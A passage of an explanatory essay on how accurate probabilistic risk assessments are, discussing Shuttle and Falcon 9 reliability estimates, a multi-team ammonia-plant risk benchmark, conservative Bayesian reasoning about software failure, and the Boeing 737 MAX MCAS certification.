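Most of the margins equal the ratio minus one. Delta's ratio of 1 would give a margin of zero, but Benjamin and colleagues recommend a margin of about 1. In the Atlas row of their table, they also write that the design "does involve" significantly new technology, though they seem to have meant "does not involve".

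### How much the ratios can bear

The table relies mainly on one example for each kind of programme, and the researchers already knew how often each rocket had failed when they described its management and time pressure. They also cite evidence from other fields, including the nuclear comparison described earlier, which gave ratios of 4 to 10. Data on aircraft equipment gave a ratio of about 6, and data on Army systems gave about 3, but only after the researchers halved the observed improvement to allow for better technology. They based that factor of two partly on the Shuttle.

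The ratio of 5 for the early Shuttle depends on a hypothetical PRA in which analysts before Challenger would have put the risk from the solid motors at about 1 in 1,500. An analyst who used the record of earlier solid rockets would have put the risk far higher, which would have made the ratio smaller. An analyst who shared the managers' views would have needed a margin in the thousands. The recommended margins can therefore make sense only for a careful assessment.

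The flights themselves say very little about the ratio. If the chance of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 10, the probability of exactly one loss in 25 flights was

25 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.20.

At 1 in 50, it was

25 × 0.02 × 0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.31.

The Shuttle's flight record up to and including Challenger slightly favours the lower risk, 1 in 50. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should have ended up about 61% confident in the lower one. Engineers have good physical reasons to think the early Shuttle was more dangerous than that, but they come from studying the seals and the foam rather than from counting losses.

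For unmanned rockets, the ratio instead compares a rocket's early failures with its later ones, without using any probabilistic risk assessment. A high ratio shows that new rockets fail much more often than mature ones, but it does not show how far an actual risk assessment was wrong.

Another approach is to count early failures across many new rockets instead of using the ratio. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) examined the first two flights of new American launch vehicles since 1980, excluding those from inexperienced developers. There were 15 failures in 151 launches, or 1 in 10, with a 90% range from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7. The sample is much larger than one programme can provide, but it includes major modifications of old rockets, which probably makes the failure rate lower than it would be for entirely new designs.

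Cross and Vesely then adjust the figure for the rocket in question. From the failure rates of engines, avionics and other parts on early flights, they estimate a 1 in 7 chance of failure for a hypothetical rocket with seven motors and engines. If ten flights go well, the estimate falls to 1 in 75. They also allow an excellent quality programme to earn some or all of this reduction before the first launch. To combine the early-flight estimate, p_e, with the PRA result, p₀, they use

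p = (1 − f)p₀ + f p_e,

where f is 1 for a wholly unproven design and falls to 0 for a mature one. The choice of f can change the answer tenfold, and it is a judgement. Ten real flights without a failure would, on their own, support only a failure probability below about 1 in 4.

### Keeping the risk model and learning from anomalies

Youngblood and Dezfuli accept that PRA cannot prove that a new spacecraft meets a demanding safety target, but they still want engineers to use it. Engineers can use a risk model to rank the known dangers and decide which to reduce first. They can also start with the target, work out how reliable each part of the system would have to be to meet it, and then decide whether they can achieve and verify that reliability.

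Youngblood and Dezfuli consider a PRA result a rough limit on how reliable a system can be once it matures. Some analysts regard the result as the risk that the mature system will have, but Youngblood and Dezfuli call this "a hope, rather than an insight". The system reaches the limit only if engineers remove the unknown risks without creating new ones, the model describes the remaining risks correctly, and every component performs as well as the model assumes. The first condition can fail, as it did with the Shuttle's foam, when a change made for unrelated reasons nearly doubled the estimated risk.

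They recommend learning from flights as quickly as possible, and not only from obvious near misses. Before a system flies, its engineers should write down its normal behaviour. Whenever the system behaves differently, they should investigate and either prevent a repeat or limit the damage it could do. O-ring erosion and foam strikes had each occurred on earlier flights before destroying a Shuttle, and NASA had failed to work out how dangerous either problem was.

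Youngblood and Dezfuli acknowledge that this approach is limited, because some failures destroy the vehicle the first time they occur, without any warning. They doubt that better procedures alone can eliminate the danger of early flights, and they predict "a very real chance" of at least one failure in the first several launches of a typical new rocket.

### A forecast for Falcon 9

Reliability growth models, like those used for software, estimate how fast a rocket will improve. Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, applied one to the rocket that was to carry NASA astronauts. It flew successfully 18 times, then broke up on its 19th flight, in June 2015, when a faulty strut inside a fuel-system tank gave way. NASA wanted the chance of losing a crew during ascent to be at most 1 in 1,000. If the escape system saved the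 crew in 85% of rocket failures, the rocket would have to succeed 99.3% of the time to meet that goal.

Their model gives the chance of failure on flight number T as

αT^(−β),

where α is the chance of failure on the first flight and β is the speed of improvement. They treated every value of α between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For β they used a prior that peaked at 0.45, close to their estimates for the Shuttle and two other rockets. At that value, the chance of failure falls by about 27% each time the number of flights doubles. The flight record alone, with its single failure at the end, fitted a rocket that was getting slightly worse. The prior outweighed this, and the combined result was a rocket that was improving.

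The forecast chance of success was 93.8% on the 20th flight and 95% by the 40th. There was only a 6% chance that reliability would exceed 99.3% by the 40th flight. Even if the rocket never failed again, the average estimate of its reliability would not reach 99.3% until flight 129.

Falcon 9 did much better than the average forecast. By the end of 2025 it had flown more than 550 times, and after 2015 only one flight had failed, in July 2024, when SpaceX lost about 20 of its own satellites because of an upper-stage problem. If the average chance of failure had kept falling at the pace Everett and Dezfuli forecast for flights 20 to 40, there would have been about 16 failures by flight 550. Their forecast allowed a small chance that the rocket would be much more reliable, so the record does not refute it, but the outcome was close to the optimistic end of its range.

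The comparison leaves out an accident in September 2016, when a Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad before a test and destroyed its satellite. The rocket was not in flight, but a customer who lost a satellite might reasonably count the accident as a failure. SpaceX also kept changing the rocket, and Cross and Vesely list three of its versions as separate new vehicles. These changes do not invalidate the comparison, because the forecast was for a developing programme, but they make it hard to apply the long record to any one version.

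The model may have overestimated the risk of failure because the rockets used to set its prior flew less often, so engineers had fewer chances to learn from them. SpaceX also began landing its boosters in late 2015 and could inspect them for damage that had not yet caused a failure. Youngblood and Dezfuli recommend this kind of learning.

Even this record does not quite support the 99.3% reliability that Everett and Dezfuli calculated, because a rocket with exactly that reliability would have an 11% chance of failing no more than once between flights 20 and 550. The record does support a reliability above 99%. Getting from there to NASA's 1 in 1,000 target depends on the escape system, which no crew on a Falcon 9 had needed to use by the end of 2025.

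## How far independent risk analyses of one system agree

Few systems ever build up a record as long as Falcon 9's. When accidents are too rare to show how accurate a risk assessment is, researchers can have several teams assess the same system separately, then compare the results.

A given accident has only one true frequency, so if two estimates of it differ, at least one is wrong. If they differ by a factor of R, at least one is off by a factor of √R or more. For example, if one team predicts an accident every 100 years and another predicts it every million years, at least one estimate is off by a factor of at least 100.

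Agreement is much weaker evidence. Suppose team i's estimate is

eᵢ = f × s × uᵢ,

where f is the true frequency, s is an error that all the teams share, and uᵢ is the team's own error. The ratio of two teams' estimates is uᵢ/uⱼ. The shared error cancels out, so no comparison between the teams can reveal it. If every team overlooks the same scenario or takes the same wrong failure rate from a handbook, their estimates may agree closely and all be wrong.

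### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 11 teams assess the same ammonia storage plant. Their results differed greatly, but the reasons could not be traced in enough detail, according to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000). A second project, also called ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find those reasons. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports its results.

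Seven teams from companies, universities and government bodies assessed another ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and equipment for unloading ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, visited the site once and could ask the staff questions. Each then used its own methods. Six teams calculated accident frequencies, and the seventh counted the safety barriers that would have to fail for an accident to happen.

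The teams identified the same main hazards, but their frequencies for 11 agreed accidents were far apart. Lauridsen and colleagues found that some teams had in effect answered different questions. For one pipe, the length they assumed ranged from 5 to 1,500 metres. For another, one team allowed for the pipe being in use only 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it was always in use. The six teams therefore recalculated their frequencies with common pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries. The table shows how many times higher the highest estimate was than the lowest for five of the accidents:

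| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Four-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the estimates now mostly agreed to within one or two orders of magnitude, except those for the truck's unloading arm. But in their own figures, the estimates for three other accidents still differed more than 100-fold. The disagreement over the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate about 600-fold. The common assumption of ten deliveries a year does not explain that increase, because the team had assumed ten from the start.

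The remaining differences came largely from the analysts' choices. Teams used different databases of failure rates, or picked different numbers from the same database. They also disagreed about which causes to include. For the truck's unloading arm, the team with the highest estimate considered four causes: the arm could break, the truck could move during unloading, a flange could be defective, or someone could connect the flanges badly. The team found data only for the first cause and had to guess values for the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total.

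Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate of about one accident in 4,800 deliveries exceptionally pessimistic. The most optimistic team estimated one in 67 million. The pessimistic team could still be right despite being outnumbered, especially since it had considered more ways for the arm to fail. The dispute would be fairly easy to settle, because by the 3/r rule, about 14,000 deliveries at similar plants without such an accident would refute the higher estimate.

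Two teams gave exactly the same accident frequency for the ship's unloading arm, 4.8 in 10,000 years, because both had multiplied eight ship visits a year by a failure rate of six per 100,000 visits. Their agreement is therefore hardly evidence that the failure rate is right.

### Rankings and decisions

Lauridsen and colleagues found better agreement on which accidents were most likely. With the common assumptions, all six teams that calculated frequencies ranked an accident at the ship's unloading arm as the most likely, even though their estimates for it differed 620-fold. Four of the six ranked one at the truck's tank as the least likely. The team that counted barriers did not account for how often each one fails. It nearly reversed this order, ranking the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely.

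The teams also differed in their estimates of how far the ammonia would spread. For the refrigerated tank, some took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that all the contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would still hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof had failed. Lauridsen and colleagues rated such differences in definition as the most important source of uncertainty in the final risk.

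Planners use these results to decide how close to a plant people may live. One common measure is the distance at which someone who was always there would have a one in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by an accident at the plant. The teams' answers ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. On another measure, all the teams judged the plant too dangerous for the surrounding population, which the organisers had deliberately made unrealistically dense. The plant was so far over the limit that even large errors did not affect the decision.

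A stated margin of error may not show planners how much independent estimates differ. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread among the teams' estimates.

Requiring everyone to use the same method is one way to make the estimates agree. The Netherlands has done this, and the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes the Dutch view that comparable results matter more than absolutely correct ones. This can be a sensible way to treat companies equally, but Pasman and Fabiano, in *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments*, call it scientifically unsatisfactory because limiting the analyst's influence does not make the model more realistic. In the formula above, requiring a single method reduces uᵢ but does not change s.

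### Useful, but not shown to be accurate

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, used these exercises to evaluate quantitative risk assessment in general, which includes PRA. They believe that such assessment, done well, "probably helps people design safer systems", but they looked for evidence of this and found very little.

They distinguish three claims. The strongest is that the calculated total risk is accurate enough to base decisions on. Rae and colleagues reject this claim because a method cannot be accurate if different people applying it to the same system get very different answers. They cite differences of up to six orders of magnitude across three European exercises. (In the third, which Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007), in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment in Central and Eastern European*, countries, describe, national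 teams reviewed an existing analysis instead of making their own.)

A weaker claim is that putting numbers on risks improves safety more than similar work without numbers. The nuclear engineer George Apostolakis has argued that the numbers help people set priorities, combine knowledge from different fields and see where they know too little. Rae and colleagues find this plausible but untested, since nobody has compared projects that used numbers with similar projects that did not. They accept the weakest claim, that the analysis has some value, but think this would hardly justify such an expensive technique.

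Their general case against the accuracy of risk assessments is convincing, but a decision needs less accuracy when the estimate is far from the limit. An American study they cite estimated the risk from two reactors at a tenth of the permitted level, so only an underestimate of more than tenfold could have hidden a violation. The ammonia exercise shows that errors of that size are quite possible, but not that every assessment contains one. The exercises also covered chemical plants, where data and methods differ from those in the nuclear industry.

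Rae and colleagues therefore listed flaws for reviewers to look for. The worst assessments record too little for anyone to reconstruct them. Others omit human error or software, or give a result that suspiciously equals the required number. An assessment without these flaws deserves more trust, but its total risk estimate could still be wrong.

### The dispute over the numbers

Jack Crawford, who had worked on weapons safety in Britain and Australia for 17 years, criticized calculated failure probabilities in *What's Wrong with the Numbers?* (2001). One analysis he had seen put the chance of a mine's fuze going off early at 1 in 10⁴⁴. Another predicted about nine mechanical failures per billion operating hours for a device in a weapon system. In a test of four such devices, two failed in less than an hour of total running time. If the prediction had been right, the chance of this happening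 would have been less than one in 20 million billion. The two failed in different ways, and the analysts had considered neither.

Crawford argued that engineers cannot assume that past failure rates will hold under new conditions, and that PRA leaves out management mistakes and accidents in which every part works as designed. But he wanted engineers to keep using PRA because it shows how to reduce the risks it covers. His cases, like Raju's example of the Boeing 787's batteries, are not a representative sample of predictions.

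In *From Our Readers*, three PRA specialists, Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002), replied that Crawford was blaming the method for bad applications of it. A PRA can include failures in which a system runs but does not do its job, such as an air conditioner that fails to cool a room, and many nuclear assessments include them. Analysts estimate the chance of common-cause failures from real events, so those figures are not arbitrary. Vesely and colleagues also said that nobody should trust a single number without a range, which is often a factor of ten or more where knowledge is lacking. They wrote that predictions with suitable definitions and ranges are generally consistent with history.

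They also conceded that most PRAs model only whether the equipment runs, which suits a system that has already worked or a copy of one. For a new system, they said, the analysts must state which kinds of failure they have modelled. If the assumptions behind a PRA stop being true, it no longer applies. That is reasonable advice to users, but it is open to Downer's objection that no accident could then count against the method. For someone deciding whether to approve a new system, the chance that an assumption is false is part of the risk.

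Vesely and colleagues trust the ranking of risks more than the total. Miller (2018), in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, disputes this, drawing on experience in the process industries. Large leaks are so rare that the uncertainty about how often each type of equipment has them can exceed the differences between types, which makes their ranking unreliable. Comparing two options can also increase the error. If their risks are 5 ± 1 and 4 ± 1, the difference could be anything from −1 to 3. However, a shared error that makes both risks ten times too high leaves their order unchanged. A ranking is therefore more reliable than the total when the main errors are shared, but not when each risk has its own large error.

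### Predicting what reactor operators will do

Vesely and colleagues recommend checking a PRA against events that happen more often than accidents, such as the near misses used in precursor analysis. Operator errors could also serve as a check, because researchers can observe them in a simulator.

In the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study, 14 crews of licensed operators handled simulated emergencies at a research centre in Halden, Norway. In one, a burst tube let radioactive water escape from the reactor's cooling circuit. In a harder version, a broken steam line hid the signs of the leak. Thirteen teams of analysts, who had not seen how the crews performed, predicted how likely crews were to fail at each task and what would make it difficult.

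The researchers could check whether the analysts had identified the hardest tasks and the reasons crews struggled. They could also refute a very optimistic prediction if a crew failed. If crews fail at a task only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of 14 crews fails is 1.4%. But if all 14 crews succeed, that supports only the conclusion that the failure probability is below about 1 in 5.

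The teams' predictions for the same task often differed widely, and many underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest tasks. It was also hard to tell whether a poor prediction came from the method or the people using it, so a follow-up study with American crews had more than one team apply each method. Neither study could test how crews behave in a real emergency, which is unexpected and puts them in danger.

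### Checking a risk assessment piece by piece

Component failure rates are easier to check. The best test Crawford could find was a study by the British company AEA Technology, which compared predicted and observed reliability for equipment in nuclear power plants and found reasonably good agreement. He pointed out that the study tested how often equipment broke down, not how often breakdowns led to accidents. Rae and colleagues add that the US nuclear regulator's data on equipment reliability are used in later risk assessments. This improves the assessments, but the same data cannot also be used to test them independently.

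Researchers at the University of Illinois, who presented work on validation at the PSAM 17 risk conference in 2024, developed an approach called probabilistic validation. It is for simulations within a PRA, such as a model of a fire spreading through a plant, when there are too few experiments to test the final prediction. Analysts use whatever data exist to estimate how uncertain each part of the simulation is. They then calculate how uncertain this makes the predicted risk and check whether that is acceptable for the decision. If it is not, the calculation shows which uncertainty to reduce first.

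Small uncertainties about a system's parts can combine into a large uncertainty about the whole. Suppose that the probability of an accident scenario is the product of five probabilities, and that testing has established each to within a factor of three. The product is typically reliable to within a factor of about 12 if the errors are independent, but it could be wrong by a factor of 243 if all five errors go the same way.

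That calculation also assumes that the analysts have combined the right parts correctly. Tests of separate parts do not reveal whether a part that works in a test would also work during an accident. As with the invented plant's generators, they cannot reveal joint failures or a cause missing from the analysis. At the ammonia plant, engineers could measure exactly how often an unloading arm breaks without learning how often a driver pulls away with the arm attached.

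## Estimating risk when the safety analysis may be wrong

If an analysis has missed a cause of failure, making the rest of it more precise will not correct the result. An assessor can allow for this by estimating the chance that the analysis is wrong. When the claimed failure probability is very small, this allowance is usually much larger than the claimed probability.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, put this into a formula. Let qL be the claimed upper limit on the probability of failure on demand, where a demand might be one flight, and let pL be the assessor's confidence that the claim is true. If the claim is false, the assessor still believes that the probability is no higher than some worse figure, qH. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

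pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH.

Suppose a manufacturer claims one failure in a billion flights. The assessor is 99% confident in the claim and is sure that the true figure is no worse than one in 1,000. The bound is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the manufacturer tightened the claim to one in a trillion, the bound would fall by only about 0.01%. Raising the assessor's confidence to 99.9% would cut it tenfold, and so would a backup system that limited qH to one in 10,000. Looking for mistakes in the analysis is therefore a better use of effort than making the calculated number smaller.

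### When an argument is unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had made a similar argument about risks to humanity. Let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the argument for its improbability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A scientific report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is unsound. The total probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

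Ord and colleagues thought one in 1,000 was, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance that a safety analysis is seriously flawed. They cited an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, although physics papers may have fewer errors than medical ones. A flaw can lie in the underlying theory, the model built from it or the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

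The main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. One analysis estimated a chance of less than two in a billion per year that it would produce a form of matter able to consume the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The analysts did make an error, because they counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the absence of anyone to observe its destruction. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out.

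Their corrected limit was one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues argue that practically any alternative to an extremely low estimate will be higher, but this correction lowered the limit. The case supports their view that expert arguments often have flaws, but it gives no reason to think that a flaw makes catastrophe likely. They concede very little basis exists for estimating P(X | not A). This is less of a problem for engineered systems, because some accepted safety claims have proved wrong and the systems' failures can be counted.

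The two formulas also differ slightly. A claim can be true even if the argument for it is unsound, so the chance of a flawed argument may exceed 1 − pL. In both cases, a second, independent argument helps. Ord and colleagues praise a study of the Large Hadron Collider which argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, and then gave further reasons why it would be safe even if they did not.

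### Finding the least favourable prior

The two-part bound applies before the system has been used. To update it with experience, an assessor needs a prior, but few assessors can justify a complete one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presents a method that requires much less. The method is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior compatible with what the assessor is willing to assert.

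Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and asserts nothing more. The most pessimistic prior consistent with that statement puts 80% of the probability at exactly one in 100,000 and the other 20% at certain failure, so the chance of failure on the first demand is about one in five. If the claimed failure probability is y and the assessor's doubt in the claim is x, the upper bound on the chance of failure on the first demand is x + y − xy, which is never smaller than x. To treat one in 1,000 as a conservative figure, an assessor who claims one in 10,000 would need 99.91% confidence in that claim.

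A single success rules out certain failure, so the least favourable prior changes. Bishop and colleagues proved that it still has only two points, with probability 1 − x at y and probability x at some higher value z. After n demands without failure, the chance of failure on the next one is

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx].

The assessor chooses the worst value of z, the one that makes this as large as possible. It is close to 1/n, because the clean record almost rules out a very high z, and a very low z would mean the system is nearly as good as claimed.

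After 1,000 safe demands, the worst z in the example is about one in 900. A system that bad has about a 33% chance of producing such a record, so its probability falls from 20% to about 8%. The bound is therefore

0.92 × 0.00001 + 0.08 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. The next table applies the formula to this claim and to a much stricter one, both held with 80% confidence:

| Demands without failure | Bound if the claim is 1 in 100,000 | Bound if the claim is 1 in a billion |
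|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |

The stricter claim makes almost no difference for the first 1,000 demands. Strigini said in a talk (2023) that proving a better qL helps "only in the long run". A limit on qH, by contrast, reduces the risk only at first. If qH is one in 1,000, the limit stops helping after about 1,000 safe demands, because by then the worst z is about one in 1,000 anyway.

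This caution can require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad started with a flat prior, under which 4,602 demands without failure give a 99% chance that the next 46 will all succeed. They then kept only the probabilities which that prior assigns to a failure rate below one in a million and below one in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior that matches those two probabilities, reaching the same conclusion takes 46,861 demands without failure.

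If the assessor has asserted only one level of confidence, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many successes there have been. This is because, under the least favourable prior, the good case is a perfect program, which the failure rules out, so only the bad case remains. To learn anything from a record that includes failures, the assessor must assert more at the start.

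### Programs that may have no faults

However long a program runs without failure, the bound cannot fall below the original claim, because under the least favourable prior a program that meets the claim fails as often as the claim allows. This is too pessimistic for a simple program that may have no dangerous faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, therefore ask the assessor for the probability that the program is fault-free.

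A fault-free program never fails, so any program's chance of running without failure for a given period is at least the probability that it is fault-free. If engineers are 90% confident that a program has no faults, it has at least a 90% chance of handling 10,000 demands without failing. To get the same assurance from a failure rate, they would have to show that the program fails on no more than about one demand in 100,000.

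Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that the public would accept this argument alone, since the remaining 10% might include a fault that crashes one flight in 100. Testing or early use has to cover that case. They again find the least favourable prior, which now has one point at zero and one at some positive failure probability. The guaranteed chance of no failure then depends on the initial confidence and on how the length of future use compares with past use:

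| Future use compared with failure-free use so far | Initially 50% sure the program is fault-free | Initially 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 83% | 97% |
| 5 times as long | 65% | 94% |
| 100 times as long | 52% | 91% |

A record without failures is good evidence about a similar amount of future use. For much longer periods, the assessor relies almost entirely on their initial confidence.

### Earning confidence by gradual deployment

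Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, used this reasoning to explain how aviation certifies software. They list four levels of software criticality from the industry's standard, DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical level and 26 for the least critical of the four. They suggest that the extra work gives regulators more confidence that the software has no dangerous faults.

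A new airliner might make 1,000 test flights, while all the aircraft of its type may eventually make up to a billion. But regulators don't need to be confident about all of those flights on the first day. If they were 90% sure that the software was fault-free, 1,000 test flights without a software failure would imply at least a 94% chance of none in the next 5,000. That is enough for ten aircraft to make five flights a day for 100 days. If those flights also had no software failures, the total of 6,000 would imply at least the same chance of none in the next 30,000.

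A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how long it lasts. If a clean record supports k times as much future use and the manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate, then t years of safe operation support another

(√(k + 1) − 1) × t

years. For k = 5, one safe year supports about 1.45 more years instead of five. In one of their examples, the manufacturer quadruples production after five years. The supported period immediately drops from 7.2 years to 4.5, and it takes about three years to recover.

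Slow deployment gives engineers more time to notice near misses and exposes fewer aircraft between the first crash and the response, but it does not remove a fault. If a fault causes a crash once in 100,000 flights, the first crash will come after about 100,000 flights on average, whether the fleet takes a month or ten years to make them.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its conditions of use change. Recent work, mostly on self-driving vehicles, relaxes this assumption. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for counting experience from before a change if there is reason to think the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor starts with 80% confidence in a safety claim. After 200 safe scenarios in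 the new setting, confidence rises to 84%. Adding 1,000 safe scenarios from the old setting raises it to 90%, but more old scenarios would add little because the assessor is still unsure whether they apply to the new setting.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

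*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing assessed the risk of MCAS activating when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and counteract it, an assumption that FAA guidance allowed. It expected them to deal with the malfunction within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Boeing therefore rated false activation as "major", two classes below "catastrophic".

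Boeing had pilots try the malfunction in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the tail. A failed sensor would also shake the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The NTSB found that neither the tests nor the safety analysis had considered how pilots would respond to all of this at once.

The rating determined how much analysis followed. FAA guidance allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Boeing also did not have to draw up a fault tree for it, according to the Indonesian investigators' findings as listed by AirInsight. The ban on single catastrophic failures did not prevent Boeing from letting MCAS act on a single sensor, because Boeing had not classed this failure as catastrophic. In its later review, the FAA (2022) listed the reliance on a single sensor among the safety issues,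 along with MCAS's ability to give repeated commands.

Airlines began flying the MAX in May 2017. On 28 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air jet gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

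Fewer than 400 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft were flying when regulators grounded them, according to PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*. If the fleet had grown steadily and each aircraft made four flights a day, totalling nine hours, the MAX had made roughly 530,000 flights in 1.2 million hours. Its two crashes amount to one in about 260,000 flights. If the true rate had been the one per billion hours allowed for catastrophic failures, the chance of two or more crashes would have been about one in 1.4 million.

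The rate of false activations was much less surprising. The limit for a "major" failure would have allowed about 12 in that time, and only three are known from these accounts. The record therefore refutes the assumption that pilots would reliably cope with the malfunction, but not the assumption that it would be rare.

The two-part formula shows how much that assumption mattered. Suppose an assessor had been 99% sure that pilots would always cope, but accepted that, if this was wrong, the MAX might crash as often as it did, about once in 600,000 hours. The 1% doubt alone would have added one crash per 60 million hours, about 17 times the permitted rate.

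After the first Boeing 737 Max crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond and then estimated the remaining risk. It expected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the design, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the analysis assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds.

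FlightGlobal reports that the FAA finished this analysis on 3 December 2018. The second crash came 14 weeks later. If the fleet averaged half its final size over the 45 years, the forecast implied one crash in about 23 million flight hours. The aircraft then in service could have flown only about 350,000 hours in those 14 weeks, so the chance of a crash in that time would have been about 1.5% if the forecast was right. By the one-in-twenty convention, the second crash refuted the new estimate too, which had again relied on an optimistic assumption about pilots.

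Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) took this as evidence that the rules were flawed. Whether the MCAS software was faulty depends on the definition of a fault. Daniels and Tudor blamed the crashes on the requirements, not the software. Strigini and Povyakalo count anything that violates the safety requirements in actual use as a fault, so MCAS had a fault by their definition.

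### The dispute over numbers

Western aviation regulators accept compliance with DO-178C in place of a measured failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini describe two groups who would leave out numerical failure probabilities. Some engineers are dissatisfied with current practice but think that nobody can estimate the probability of failure from design faults. They consider the attempt a waste of resources that tempts people to deceive themselves, and would rather improve the methods of assurance. Others think current practice is right because nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

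Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two groups need probabilities to settle their own disagreement. To decide whether current methods are good enough, the groups have to ask how often systems that pass will cause accidents. Littlewood and Strigini consider it a benefit of the probabilistic approach that it shows when confidence is limited.

British nuclear regulators require both good development and independent checks, including statistical testing. The protection software at Sizewell B was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, as Bishop and colleagues recount in their 2011 paper. A review then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. The regulators accepted the new figure on the evidence of good development and analysis,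 and extensive testing later supported it. But nobody had said how confident they needed to be in either figure, or how to treat the remaining doubt.

The sceptics can fairly ask how an assessor arrives at a probability of 80% or 99%. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that people judge probabilities well mainly when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. Software experts see few comparable products and seldom learn their true failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer judgements from them, but it cannot make those judgements accurate. Its advantage is that an error rate of one in 100 among safety claims is far easier to check than a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

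### How often accepted claims prove wrong

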